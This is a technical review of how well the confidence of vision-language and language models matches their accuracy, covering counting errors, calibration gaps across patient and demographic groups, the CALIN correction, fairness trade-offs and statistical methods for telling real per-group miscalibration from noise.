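There is less published evidence on counting questions than on the other categories, though they have a reputation for confident errors. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,000 counting questions and report that token confidence in the number often exceeded 0.90 when the count was wrong. Qwen2-VL-7B got only 28.8% of the counting questions right, compared with 87.4% of yes/no questions about whether an object was present.

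*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem, but the two papers share a lead author, models and data, so it is not an independent check. Neither paper reports an ECE for counting or gives a figure for "frequently".

Both papers use the example of a photograph of three baseball players. LLaVA answered "Four" with a token confidence of 0.92, although its attention (the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the answer) formed three separate clusters. According to the papers, the visual part of the model correctly separated the three players, and the error arose when the language part turned this into a word. The language part gave "Four" a high probability because the word fitted the sentence, regardless of what the picture showed.

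The evidence for this account is weak. The attention weights come from the language model's layers, so they don't show what the visual part computed. Three clusters might match three players by chance. Across 3,090 questions of several kinds, the number of clusters had a correlation of 0.001 with whether the answer was right. A better test would check whether the clusters match the true number of objects when the model miscounts, but neither paper reports one. According to the first paper, PaliGemma also lacks this mechanism, yet all three models make confident miscounts.

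The papers add that repeated sampling exposes such errors because the model's answer varies between "Four" and "Three", but this seems inconsistent with the example. Their sampling method keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping once their total probability reaches 0.90. If "Four" has a probability of 0.92, it is the only token kept, so every sample should contain "Four" unless the wording before it varies.

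*CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence about where counting goes wrong. It used 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, such as rows of bottle caps, with a black box covering part of each pattern. The models had to give the total, including the hidden objects. Error is the difference between the model's count and the true count, divided by their sum, so GPT-4o's answer of 23 bottle caps when there were 19 is an error of 9.5%. Covering part of the pattern raised the average error from 13.3% to 14.8% for GPT-4o and from 19.0% to 29.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B. People had an error of 3.8% on a sample of the covered photographs.

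When the researchers supplied the coordinates of every object as text, GPT-4o's error fell to 2.9% and Qwen2-VL's to 9.6%. The language part can evidently count fairly well from a list, so most of the difficulty must lie in extracting the objects from the image. The visual part may fail to separate them, or the information may be lost on its way to the language part. The explanation of the baseball players depends on the second possibility.

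Pothiraj and colleagues measured confidence only for Qwen2-VL, using its stated confidence and the agreement among 20 of its answers. Both tended to be somewhat higher when the counting error was smaller, especially on photographs. This pattern did not always hold when objects were hidden, and the researchers conclude that the model can be overconfident in those cases. They plotted confidence against the size of the error rather than against accuracy, so their plots don't give a calibration error. For example, an answer of 20 when the truth is 19 is wrong, but its error is only 2.6%.

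### Difficulty, rare training data or language habits?

When a model's confidence hardly varies, as with Qwen2-VL-2B and apparently GPT-4.1, its worst-calibrated groups are the hardest ones.

But difficulty alone can't explain where confidence fails. The classifiers' accuracy fell equally on damaged images and new varieties, but their confidence fell less on the new varieties. PLIP was more accurate on tissue slides than on retinal images, yet its ECE was twice as large on the slides.

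Rare or narrow training data is the explanation with the strongest support, because Su and colleagues changed the number of varieties while keeping the number of images fixed. The CLIP results also support it, since overconfidence grew with distance from the trained classes. All of this evidence comes from models that choose from a fixed list of labels, so it is uncertain how much of it applies to models that generate text.

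Models plausibly rely on language habits when counting. In a version of the hidden-object test with simple drawn shapes, GPT-4o favoured answers such as 8, 9, 10 and 12, while InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL favoured 5 and 10. Pothiraj and colleagues suggest that these numbers are common in text or in everyday groupings. Such a habit could make a wrong number highly probable whatever the image shows, as when a model calls a pirate's eagle a parrot. If so, a model should be more confident when it wrongly answers 10 than when it wrongly answers 11 or 13. None of the three counting papers makes this comparison, although it would need only the token probabilities of an open model.

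## Is confidence equally reliable for different groups of people?

Groups can also be defined by the people in an image, such as their age, sex or skin tone. There is much less evidence on these groups than on groups defined by the kind of question or image. Hall, Gustafson and colleagues ran an early test in *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups* (2023). They used 25,215 photographs whose annotations mentioned only men or only women, so gender means gender as an annotator perceived it. For each of 408 concepts, such as "necktie", they compared a model's ECE on photographs of men with that on photographs of women.

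Many concepts had a large difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between genders in both models tested, Detic (which draws boxes around objects) and LSeg (which labels every pixel). Both models build on CLIP, but Hall and colleagues left CLIP itself out of this test because it doesn't produce probabilities when several labels can apply to the same image. They interpret a higher ECE for men as better calibration for men, but a higher ECE means worse calibration, so their account of which gender a model favours should be read with care.

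They also found that averaging over concepts hid differences in average precision, a measure of how well a model recognises a concept. They didn't check whether it also hid differences in ECE, but it could. Some of the differences may come from the labels. For example, annotators had tagged some halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck, as neckties.

### Calibration gaps by age and sex

The most direct evidence on a model that writes answers comes from *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness* (Shen, Szeto and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o-mini. The model had to detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye, malignancy in skin lesion images, and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays. Each prompt contained four worked examples from other patients, then the new image and the patient's sex or age. The researchers measured the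 model's token confidence.

The study defines the calibration gap as the average difference in ECE between two groups:

gap = average over pairs of groups (a, b) of | ECE_a − ECE_b |

Sex gives one pair of groups, and so does age, which the study splits at 60. Combining sex and age gives four groups and six pairs.

The gap in expected calibration error (ECE) between age groups was 0.194 on eye images, 0.303 on skin images and 0.233 on chest X-rays. The gap between sexes was about 0.05 on all three. On skin images, the overall ECE was 0.237. If the two age groups' errors didn't cancel out in that overall figure, one group had an ECE of 0.07 to 0.10 and the other 0.37 to 0.41. The study doesn't report which group was worse.

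### How CALIN corrects the confidence

Shen and colleagues also propose a correction called CALIN. It needs the model's token probabilities but no labelled patients beyond the four examples.

CALIN first prompts the model for a diagnosis with the worked examples but without an image or a named group, for example "Does an arbitrary fundus show glaucoma?" (the fundus is the back of the eye). It then weights each label by 1 divided by its no-image probability, on the assumption that an unbiased model would split its probability evenly between "yes" and "no". Repeating the question with each group named, such as the fundus "of a male", gives a separate set of weights for each group.

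These group weights can be unstable, so CALIN pulls them towards the overall weights:

blended weight = overall + (group − overall) × exp( −|group − overall| / (√α + 1) )

Here α is the largest difference between a group weight and the corresponding overall weight. CALIN keeps a smaller share of the difference when a group weight is farther from the overall one. For a new image, CALIN multiplies each label's probability by the blended weight and applies softmax, which exponentiates the two products and divides each result by their sum.

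Suppose that, without an image, the model gives malignancy a probability of 0.20 for an unspecified patient, 0.10 for a younger one and 0.30 for an older one. The weights for "malignant" and "benign" are then:

| Patient | Overall weights | Group weights | Blended weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 5.00 and 1.25 | 10.00 and 1.11 | 6.07 and 1.12 |
| Older | 5.00 and 1.25 | 3.33 and 1.43 | 4.00 and 1.42 |

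If the model assigns a lesion a 0.50 probability of malignancy, CALIN raises this to 0.92 for a younger patient and 0.78 for an older one.

### What CALIN achieved

The table shows each measure before and after the correction.

| Images | Test patients | Accuracy | ECE | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by sex and age combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 364 | 78.3% → 78.6% | 0.191 → 0.060 | 0.048 → 0.015 | 0.194 → 0.095 | 0.152 → 0.061 |
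| Skin | 1,062 | 74.8% → 74.8% | 0.237 → 0.027 | 0.050 → 0.044 | 0.303 → 0.031 | 0.207 → 0.031 |
| Chest | 1,062 | 66.4% → 68.6% | 0.281 → 0.171 | 0.049 → 0.037 | 0.233 → 0.016 | 0.163 → 0.035 |

Every calibration measure improved, and accuracy did not fall. But a small gap between groups only means that their ECEs are similar. On chest X-rays, the age gap fell to 0.016 while overall ECE was still 0.171, so both age groups remained badly calibrated.

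Even on skin images, where overall ECE and the age gap are both low, neither age group is necessarily well calibrated. Suppose the model is right 91% of the time on younger patients and 61% on older ones, with a confidence of 0.98 for everyone. This would produce roughly the ECE and age gap measured before the correction. Lowering every confidence to 0.75 would bring overall ECE below 0.01 and the age gap to 0.02, but the model would then be underconfident by 0.16 on younger patients and overconfident by 0.14 on older ones. The age gap would be low because it compares absolute errors, and overall ECE would be low because the errors cancel. Each group's signed gap between confidence and accuracy would show whether this happened, but the study doesn't report it.

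CALIN also changes confidence for a reason unrelated to groups. If the no-image answers are perfectly even, all the weights are 2, and the softmax step turns a confidence of 1.00 into 0.88. GPT-4o-mini was probably very overconfident (its accuracy and ECE suggest an average confidence between 0.94 and 0.98), so this reduction alone would have improved its calibration.

Shen and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on skin images. The overall weights alone, with the same softmax step, reduced ECE only to 0.226 and the age gap to 0.298, so flattening can't be the whole explanation. The group weights alone reduced ECE to 0.141 and the age gap to 0.227, and had the smallest gap by sex (0.008), but accuracy fell to 64.9%.

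The blend did much better than either part, which is odd because each blended weight lies between the overall weight and the group weight. This could happen if the two sets of weights err in opposite directions. The result could also depend on the four example patients, and the study reports no repeated runs with other examples. The choice of examples may matter in itself. In a test of OpenFlamingo, an older multimodal model, *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that adding worked examples improved classification of skin lesions on darker skin and worsened it on lighter skin.

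All of these results come from one small, old model. The eye test included only 118 men, so chance alone could produce a noticeable gap.

### Should the answer be even without an image?

Shen and colleagues justify the even split by assuming that nobody can identify the correct diagnosis without seeing the image. That is true, but one diagnosis can still be more likely than the other. If 10% of the lesions in younger patients and 30% of those in older patients are malignant, a calibrated model that has not seen the image should answer 0.10 and 0.30, the no-image answers in the example above. CALIN would treat these answers as bias and change a correct probability of 0.50 for a younger patient's lesion to 0.92.

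A model's answer without an image probably mixes real disease rates, stereotypes and the influence of the worked examples. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) shows how strongly the answer can depend on the patient's description. Vohra asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose an image that was not attached, 100 times for each description. When the patient was a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94% of runs, but it never gave a diagnosis when the prompt left out the description. GPT-5.4 diagnosed melanoma in 40% of runs for the same man, while its most common answer for every description of a 32-year-old was a benign mole. Gemini almost always declined to give a diagnosis.

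Melanoma is more common in older white men, and Vohra points out that this test can't distinguish bias from accurate knowledge of disease rates. CALIN can't distinguish them either. But Claude's 94% is far too high to be a disease rate, and the answer disappeared entirely when Vohra wrote "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole". Some correction of no-image answers therefore seems justified, but the target should be each group's disease rate rather than an even split. That would require knowing the rate among the patients who will be tested.

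The good results on skin images suggest that the assumption did little harm there, or that other effects of the correction outweighed the harm. A stricter test would check whether the corrected probabilities are too high in a group where the disease is rare.

### Identity cues in medical questions

Mentioning a patient's identity in the prompt could also change a model's confidence. *Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested this with text alone, adding one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both to 2,364 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Nine language models answered each version ten times with the options reshuffled, which gave a form of agreement confidence.

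Adding that the patient "identifies as homosexual" lowered accuracy and raised the Brier score for all nine models. The effect was largest for OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, whose accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points and Brier score rose by 32%. Adding "heterosexual" instead lowered its accuracy by 2.7 points and raised its Brier score by 13.5%, so part of the effect comes from adding any such irrelevant sentence. The difference in Brier score between the two versions was statistically significant for six of the nine models.

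Testoni and Calixto call this a "calibration crisis", which seems too strong. The "homosexual" sentence raised ECE by at most 0.036 for any model, by 0.019 for OpenBioLLM-70B and by almost nothing for GPT-5.1. For OpenBioLLM-70B, the fall in accuracy from 77.4% to 70.2% would by itself raise the Brier score's uncertainty term from 0.175 to 0.209, about as much as the whole score rose. The match is approximate because the study computes accuracy from single answers and the Brier score from majority answers. For most models, confidence fell along with accuracy, which limited the harm to calibration. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy, however, fell by 3.1 points and its confidence by only 0.1.

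Mentioning religion along with sexual orientation often, but not always, made the effect larger. OpenBioLLM-70B lost less accuracy when the prompt described the patient as homosexual and Catholic (5.1 points) than when it mentioned only homosexuality.

The researchers also retested three models without the answer options. All three again lost accuracy with the "homosexual" sentence, but only GPT-5.1's Brier score clearly worsened, by 5.3%. In one case, GPT-5.1 switched from the correct cause of a patient's kidney failure to an HIV-related cause that nothing in the case supported, and its confidence stayed high.

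This experiment measures how confidence changes with a label when the medical facts stay the same. It doesn't show whether confidence is equally reliable for real patients from these groups, whose symptoms and histories may differ. It also doesn't test whether a multimodal model would respond the same way to a person's appearance in a photograph.

### Skin tone, race and region

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published measurement of how well calibrated a multimodal language model is for people of different skin tones, races or regions. Recent studies of these groups measure other things:

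| Study | Groups | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *FOCUS* (2026), retinal images | Patient subgroups | Differences in accuracy, AUROC and error rates |
| *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), face matching | Gender and ethnicity | Error rates |
| *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025), skin disease | Skin tone | Performance and differences in predictions |
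| *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), everyday culture | Country or region | Accuracy |

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) came closest to answering this question. It compared the performance of six CLIP-style models by age, sex and race, but plotted calibration curves only for all patients together. Three of the models gave nearly every image a probability around 0.5, so their confidence would have been of little use for any group.

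In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) measured token probabilities by skin tone, race, age and gender. They showed five small multimodal models 5,010 photographs of faces and asked whether each person had traits such as loyalty or rudeness. The probability of "yes" differed between groups for nearly every trait. This is good evidence of bias, but a photograph can't show whether someone is loyal, so there is no correct answer to check the confidence against.

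Differences in accuracy between groups give some reason to expect differences in calibration. In *BLEnD-Vis*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 95% of the image questions about China and 67% of those about Algeria. If it was about equally confident for both countries, it was much more overconfident about Algeria, but the accuracy figures don't measure its confidence.

The closest measurement of calibration by region comes from *MSQA* (2026), a set of text questions about many cultures. GPT-5.2 had the lowest reported expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.341, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.391, while Qwen3-Next had 0.682. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated a confidence above 90%. These results show severe overconfidence on culturally specific questions overall, but they don't show which regions fare worst.

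### Equal calibration or equal error rates?

Someone might also want a diagnostic model to make errors equally often in every group. That goal generally conflicts with calibration within each group if the disease is more common in one group than another.

The conflict concerns the probability of disease, which is easy to calculate from the model's confidence in its answer. For example, a confidence of 0.8 in "no disease" is a 0.2 probability of disease. Suppose a model gives every patient a disease probability of either 0.8 or 0.2 and is perfectly calibrated in both age groups, and a doctor treats 0.8 as a positive result.

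| | 1,000 older patients | 1,000 younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Given 0.8 | 500, of whom 400 are ill | 300, of whom 240 are ill |
| Given 0.2 | 500, of whom 100 are ill | 700, of whom 140 are ill |
| Ill in total | 500 (50%) | 380 (38%) |
| Healthy patients with a positive result | 100 of 500 (20%) | 60 of 620 (10%) |
| Ill patients with a negative result | 100 of 500 (20%) | 140 of 380 (37%) |

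A score of 0.8 or 0.2 means the same thing in both age groups, but the model misses 37% of the younger patients who are ill and 20% of the older ones.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version of this result. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for ill people in every group, and the same average score for healthy people in every group. The last two generalise equal error rates. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, here the share of people who are ill. If all three hold approximately, then prediction must be close to perfect or the base rates close to equal.

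The reason is fairly simple. Let p be a group's base rate, s₁ the average score of its ill members and s₀ the average score of its healthy members. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to p:

p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

Rearranging gives p / (1 − p) = s₀ / (1 − s₁). Two groups with the same s₁ and s₀ must therefore have the same p, unless prediction is perfect (s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0).

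*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan et al., 2017) shows that calibration is compatible with only one equal-error condition, such as equal false-negative rates. Methods that meet that condition do no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) gives the formula for Pleiss and colleagues' method, which replaces a random share of the scores in the better-served group with that group's base rate.

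In the example, the average score of ill patients is 0.68 if they are older and 0.58 if they are younger. To equalise these averages, the method would have to replace the scores of 56% of the older patients with 0.50. The model would stay calibrated, but most older patients would get the same score whether they were ill or healthy. The average score of healthy older patients would also rise from 0.32 to 0.42, widening the gap with healthy younger patients, whose average is 0.26.

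The debate began with COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again. Its critics found that it overestimated risk more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Each side had a point, because the critics were measuring the balance of errors between groups and the defenders were measuring calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one measure over the other.

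The argument for calibration by group is that a score should mean the same for everyone. If 0.8 means a 90% risk in one group and 70% in another, a decision-maker has a reason to treat people with the same score differently. Calibration by group also doesn't depend on a cut-off, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes, so it makes sense even when a score only informs a person's judgement. Multicalibration requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) reports that ordinary training for accuracy often produces calibration by group.

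Those who prioritize equal error rates argue from the position of the person affected. They say that a healthy person doesn't deserve a higher score just because more people in the same group are ill, and that an ill younger patient gains little from knowing that the score was calibrated. Calibration also doesn't guarantee useful predictions, since a model that gave everyone in a group that group's base rate would be calibrated.

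The theorem is about average scores, so it doesn't rule out every compromise. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a suitably designed calibrated score can lead a rational decision-maker to make decisions with equal error rates across groups. A model far from meeting either condition can also improve on both. On eye images, for example, CALIN reduced the calibration gaps and raised a ratio that compares error rates between groups from 0.20 to 0.34, where 1 means equal.

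If people will read a confidence score as a probability, calibration within each group seems the better first requirement, because a miscalibrated score would mislead them. Error rates still need a separate check at the cut-off a hospital uses. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) provides such a check for 117 chest X-ray classifiers. Within each of two hospitals, no classifier had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. But at a shared cut-off, the gap between the highest and lowest group false-positive rates was typically 12 percentage points in one hospital and 6 in the other. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the cut-off for each group before retraining a model. They didn't measure calibration, so the gaps could come from miscalibrated scores, different disease rates or both.

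## How can one tell a real group failure from noise?

A small group's ECE will usually be higher than a large group's, even if the model is perfectly calibrated on both. ECE adds up absolute gaps between accuracy and confidence, so a bin whose accuracy is too high by chance can't offset one whose accuracy is too low.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated group has 100 answers spread evenly over five bins, with confidence and true accuracy near 0.8 in each. The measured accuracy of the 20 answers in a bin has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.089, and its average distance from the true value is about four fifths of that, or 0.07. ECE averages these gaps across bins, so the expected ECE is about 0.07, although the true error is 0. With 10,000 answers, the expected ECE is about 0.007.

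The expected ECE of a calibrated group is roughly 0.8 × √(a(1 − a) × B / N), where a is the accuracy, B the number of bins and N the number of answers. Using 15 bins instead of five raises it to about 0.12 for the group of 100 answers. Noise inflates ECE less when the true error is larger. If a model is overconfident by 0.30 in every bin, noise widens the measured gap about as often as it narrows it, so the errors mostly cancel.

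### An apparent gap between skin tones

Unequal group sizes can make calibration appear to differ between groups when it doesn't. In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier to detect malignant skin lesions. Their data had about 20 times as many light-skinned cases as dark-skinned ones. Several calibration measures were significantly worse for dark-skinned patients, but the differences disappeared when the researchers cut the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one.

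A smaller test set also makes real differences harder to detect, so this result alone doesn't prove that the original gap was spurious. Ricci Lara and colleagues therefore simulated a perfectly calibrated model, and its ECE still rose when they kept only 10% of the data. The study shows that the original comparison was no evidence of a calibration difference between the groups, but it doesn't establish that the classifier was equally calibrated for both.

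Chance can also explain some of the gaps reported for GPT-4o-mini. The eye test included only 118 men and 246 women. With groups that small, a model equally overconfident for both sexes would show an average difference in ECE of about 0.04 by chance, close to the measured gap of 0.048. The age gap of 0.194 is much harder to explain by chance.

### An interval for the signed gap

The signed gap is not inflated in this way, because chance errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model answers 100 chart questions with a confidence of 0.85 each and gets 76 right. The gap is −0.09, with a standard error of √(0.76 × 0.24 / 100) = 0.043. The 95% confidence interval is −0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.043, or −0.17 to −0.01. The model is probably overconfident on charts, but its true gap could be anywhere from trivial to serious.

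If confidence varies between answers, the standard error of the average gap between correctness and confidence is the standard deviation of that gap across answers, divided by the square root of the number of answers. The formula fails when a small group has no errors or no right answers, because it can then give a standard error of zero.

A bootstrap interval works for almost any measure. One draws as many answers as the group contains, at random and with replacement, and recomputes the measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the test has several questions about each image, the answers are not independent, so one should draw whole images with all their answers, as *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) does for medical models. Yang and colleagues draw benchmarks first and then questions within each, which also accounts for the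 choice of benchmarks.

Sampling noise inflates the ECE estimate, and each bootstrap resample adds more noise. The bootstrap interval for a perfectly calibrated group will therefore usually exclude zero, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence that a group is miscalibrated.

Real errors can cancel in the signed gap too, so a report needs ECE as well.

### Baselines and debiased estimates

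Simulation shows what ECE to expect from a calibrated group of the same size. Each simulated group keeps the real group's confidences but marks answers right or wrong at random, so that an answer with a confidence of 0.85 is marked right with probability 0.85. Across many simulations of the group of 100 answers in five bins, ECE averages 0.07 and exceeds about 0.11 only 5% of the time, so a measured ECE of 0.10 would be consistent with good calibration.

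Debiased estimators instead subtract the expected inflation. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, analyse one from weather forecasting that applies to the squared error:

debiased squared error = Σ (n_b / N) × [ (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² − accuracy_b × (1 − accuracy_b) / (n_b − 1) ]

The second term estimates how much of the squared gap in bin b comes from noise. For example, if 15 of 20 answers at a confidence of 0.80 are right, the squared gap is 0.0025 and this term is 0.0099, so the bin contributes a negative amount. These negative values offset bins where chance made the gap too large.

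Absolute gaps have no equally simple correction. Kumar and colleagues add simulated noise to the measured accuracy of each bin, calculate how much ECE rises on average, and subtract that rise from the original ECE. In their tests on image classifiers, this was clearly more accurate than ordinary ECE, especially with few answers or many bins. But it doesn't remove all the inflation. In the example with 100 answers, where the true error is 0, it would lower the expected ECE from 0.07 to about 0.04. Berta and colleagues prove that no estimator of calibration error can be unbiased, even in the simplest setting.

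*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) recommends equal-mass bins, either with a debiased estimator or with the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. The debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated models, and the other method was better for models with realistic errors.

Roelofs and colleagues also simulated how much data it takes to detect miscalibration with these measures. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 percentage points, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers. Using the signed gap takes less data if all the errors are in the same direction. At an accuracy near 0.8, about 125 answers give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 points, and about 3,100 give the same chance of detecting a gap of 2 points.

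### Testing many groups

Testing 20 groups at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average, even if the model is calibrated on all of them. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 groups, each group's p-value must be at or below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the groups overlap. A confidence interval must then extend about 3.02 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. If the chart questions were one of 20 groups, their interval would run from −0.22 to +0.04. Because that includes zero, the evidence of overconfidence would no longer be convincing.

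The Bonferroni correction misses many real failures when there are many groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is at most 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests, and flags every group up to that point.

The choice of multiple-comparison correction can change a published conclusion. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) compared the average score from several prompts with the score from one selected prompt, on 14 combinations of model and dataset. Averaging lowered ECE in 12 and raised it in two, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.040 for the two increases. Neither increase is significant at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0036, but both would be significant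 under Benjamini–Hochberg if the other 12 p-values are small.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that the right correction depends on the claim. They use strict bounds that hold for all groups at once to certify that a model performs adequately, but only limit the share of false alarms when flagging possible problems, because wrongly certifying a group does more harm than wrongly flagging one. They applied this to COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest, using data on 6,781 defendants in 58 overlapping groups by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false-positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, with at most 10% of the flags expected to be false. Testing against a tolerance also avoids flagging large groups for trivial errors. Their method covers measures that are averages over individual cases, including the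 signed gap but not ECE.

Summaries of how much groups differ have the same problem. If ten groups of 100 answers all have a true accuracy of 0.8 and the same confidence, the highest and lowest signed gaps will still differ by about 0.12 on average. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the observed variance between groups overstates the true variance by the average sampling variance within them, and that ordinary bootstrap intervals make this worse. On a census dataset about income, the usual measures indicated significant differences between groups, but the paper's corrected estimate did not.

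A measure of the worst group's miscalibration also has to account for noise. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) divide each group's miscalibration by the standard deviation it would have under perfect calibration. They found that their measure was noisy without this step. But the scaled measure ranks groups by the strength of the evidence for miscalibration rather than by its size. For example, at a confidence of 0.90, a gap of 0.04 between confidence and accuracy over 10,000 answers ranks above a gap of 0.50 over 50 answers.

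The most convincing check is to test the suspected group on new data. The largest measured gap is probably due in part to chance, so it tends to shrink on new questions. An author who suspects that a model is miscalibrated on charts can collect another few hundred chart questions and run a single test at the 5% level. If new questions are unavailable, the author can split the data at the start, using one half to find suspicious groups and the other to confirm them. Confirming on separate data matters even more when software searches for unlabelled groups, because it may try thousands.

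### Which groups are legitimate?

A group is legitimate if someone could tell which of the model's answers belong to it without knowing the correct answers, which are unknown when the model gives its confidence. Answers can therefore be grouped by the type of question, the source of the image, the age of the person shown or the model's own answer, but not by the correct answer.

Suppose a content moderator flags 1,000 posts as harmful with a confidence of 0.8, and 800 of them are harmful. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But when the posts are grouped by true label, it looks underconfident by 0.20 on the 800 harmful posts, where it is always right, and overconfident by 0.80 on the 200 benign posts, where it is always wrong.

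Judging forecasters only on disasters rewards those who always predict disaster. In a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015), the best possible forecast had an average error of 0.64, and a deliberately exaggerated one had 2.51. When only the highest 5% of outcomes were kept, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by the prediction instead and averaging the outcomes, as a calibration check does.

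### Safety-Flag

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had language models decide whether to flag about 1,400 texts from seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. When the results are split by the true answer, Llama-3.1-8B had a token-confidence ECE of 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on benign ones. Hu describes the model as nearly perfectly calibrated on harmful texts.

That description is misleading. The model flagged about 92% of harmful texts and 85% of benign ones, so 52% of its flags were right, as were 66% of its decisions not to flag. If it had kept the same decisions but reported exactly those two numbers as its confidence, it would have been calibrated for both kinds of decision. The ECEs would then have been:

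| Confidence | Harmful texts | Benign texts | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as measured | 0.030 | 0.730 | 0.368 |
| Same decisions, calibrated confidence | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |

Correcting the model's confidence would raise its ECE on harmful texts from 0.03 to 0.49. The original ECE was low because the model flagged nearly every text, with about 90% confidence nearly every time, and flagging happens to be correct for harmful texts.

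The two figures show that the model is usually wrong about benign texts and is confident when it makes these errors. They also help predict how the model would perform on a different mix of texts. If only 5% of texts were harmful and the model behaved the same way on each kind, its accuracy would fall from 54% to about 19%, with almost no change in confidence. But nobody could use the figures to adjust the confidence of a new decision, because that would require knowing whether the text is harmful.

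Splitting by benchmark is legitimate and reveals real differences. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE ranged from 0.218 on BeaverTails to 0.470 on Ethics. With about 200 texts in each, that gap is far too large to be due to chance.

### A procedure for a per-group report

1. Before marking any answers, list the groups, using only information available without the correct answers. Choose the largest acceptable gap, such as 0.05, and set some data aside for confirmation.
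2. For each group, give the number of answers and of distinct images, the accuracy, the average confidence, and the signed gap with a 95% interval. Say how many answers lacked a confidence.
3. Give each group's ECE, using the same bins for all groups, next to the average and 95th percentile of a simulated calibrated group of the same size.
4. Correct for every group tested, including those left out of the report.
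5. Retest the flagged groups on the data set aside, and report the gap found there.
6. If an interval includes both zero and an unacceptable gap, call the result inconclusive. Leaving out small groups would hide the people or questions with the least evidence, and calling them calibrated would be unjustified.

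## How can miscalibrated groups be found when nobody has labelled them?

A model may be miscalibrated on inputs that don't match any recorded category. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of image classifiers that detect a collapsed lung. They often rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they fail on patients who don't have one yet. If a hospital records each patient's age and sex but not whether a drain is visible, splitting the data by recorded category won't reveal the problem.

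A recorded category can also be too coarse. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) corrected a confidence score for the text-only model Qwen3-8B topic by topic. On computer-security questions with a corrected confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% when it didn't, although average confidence was about 76% in both cases. The percentages imply 34 answers with several plausible alternatives and 53 without. This is a small, hand-picked example, but the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group is at least about three times its standard error.

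### Recorded categories, clusters and tags

Splitting the data by a recorded category works if the data include the property that defines the miscalibrated group. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked the text-only model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by comparing repeated answers. The overall reliability curve was close to the diagonal. When they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. They could make this split only because their questions came from a knowledge base that lists nationality.

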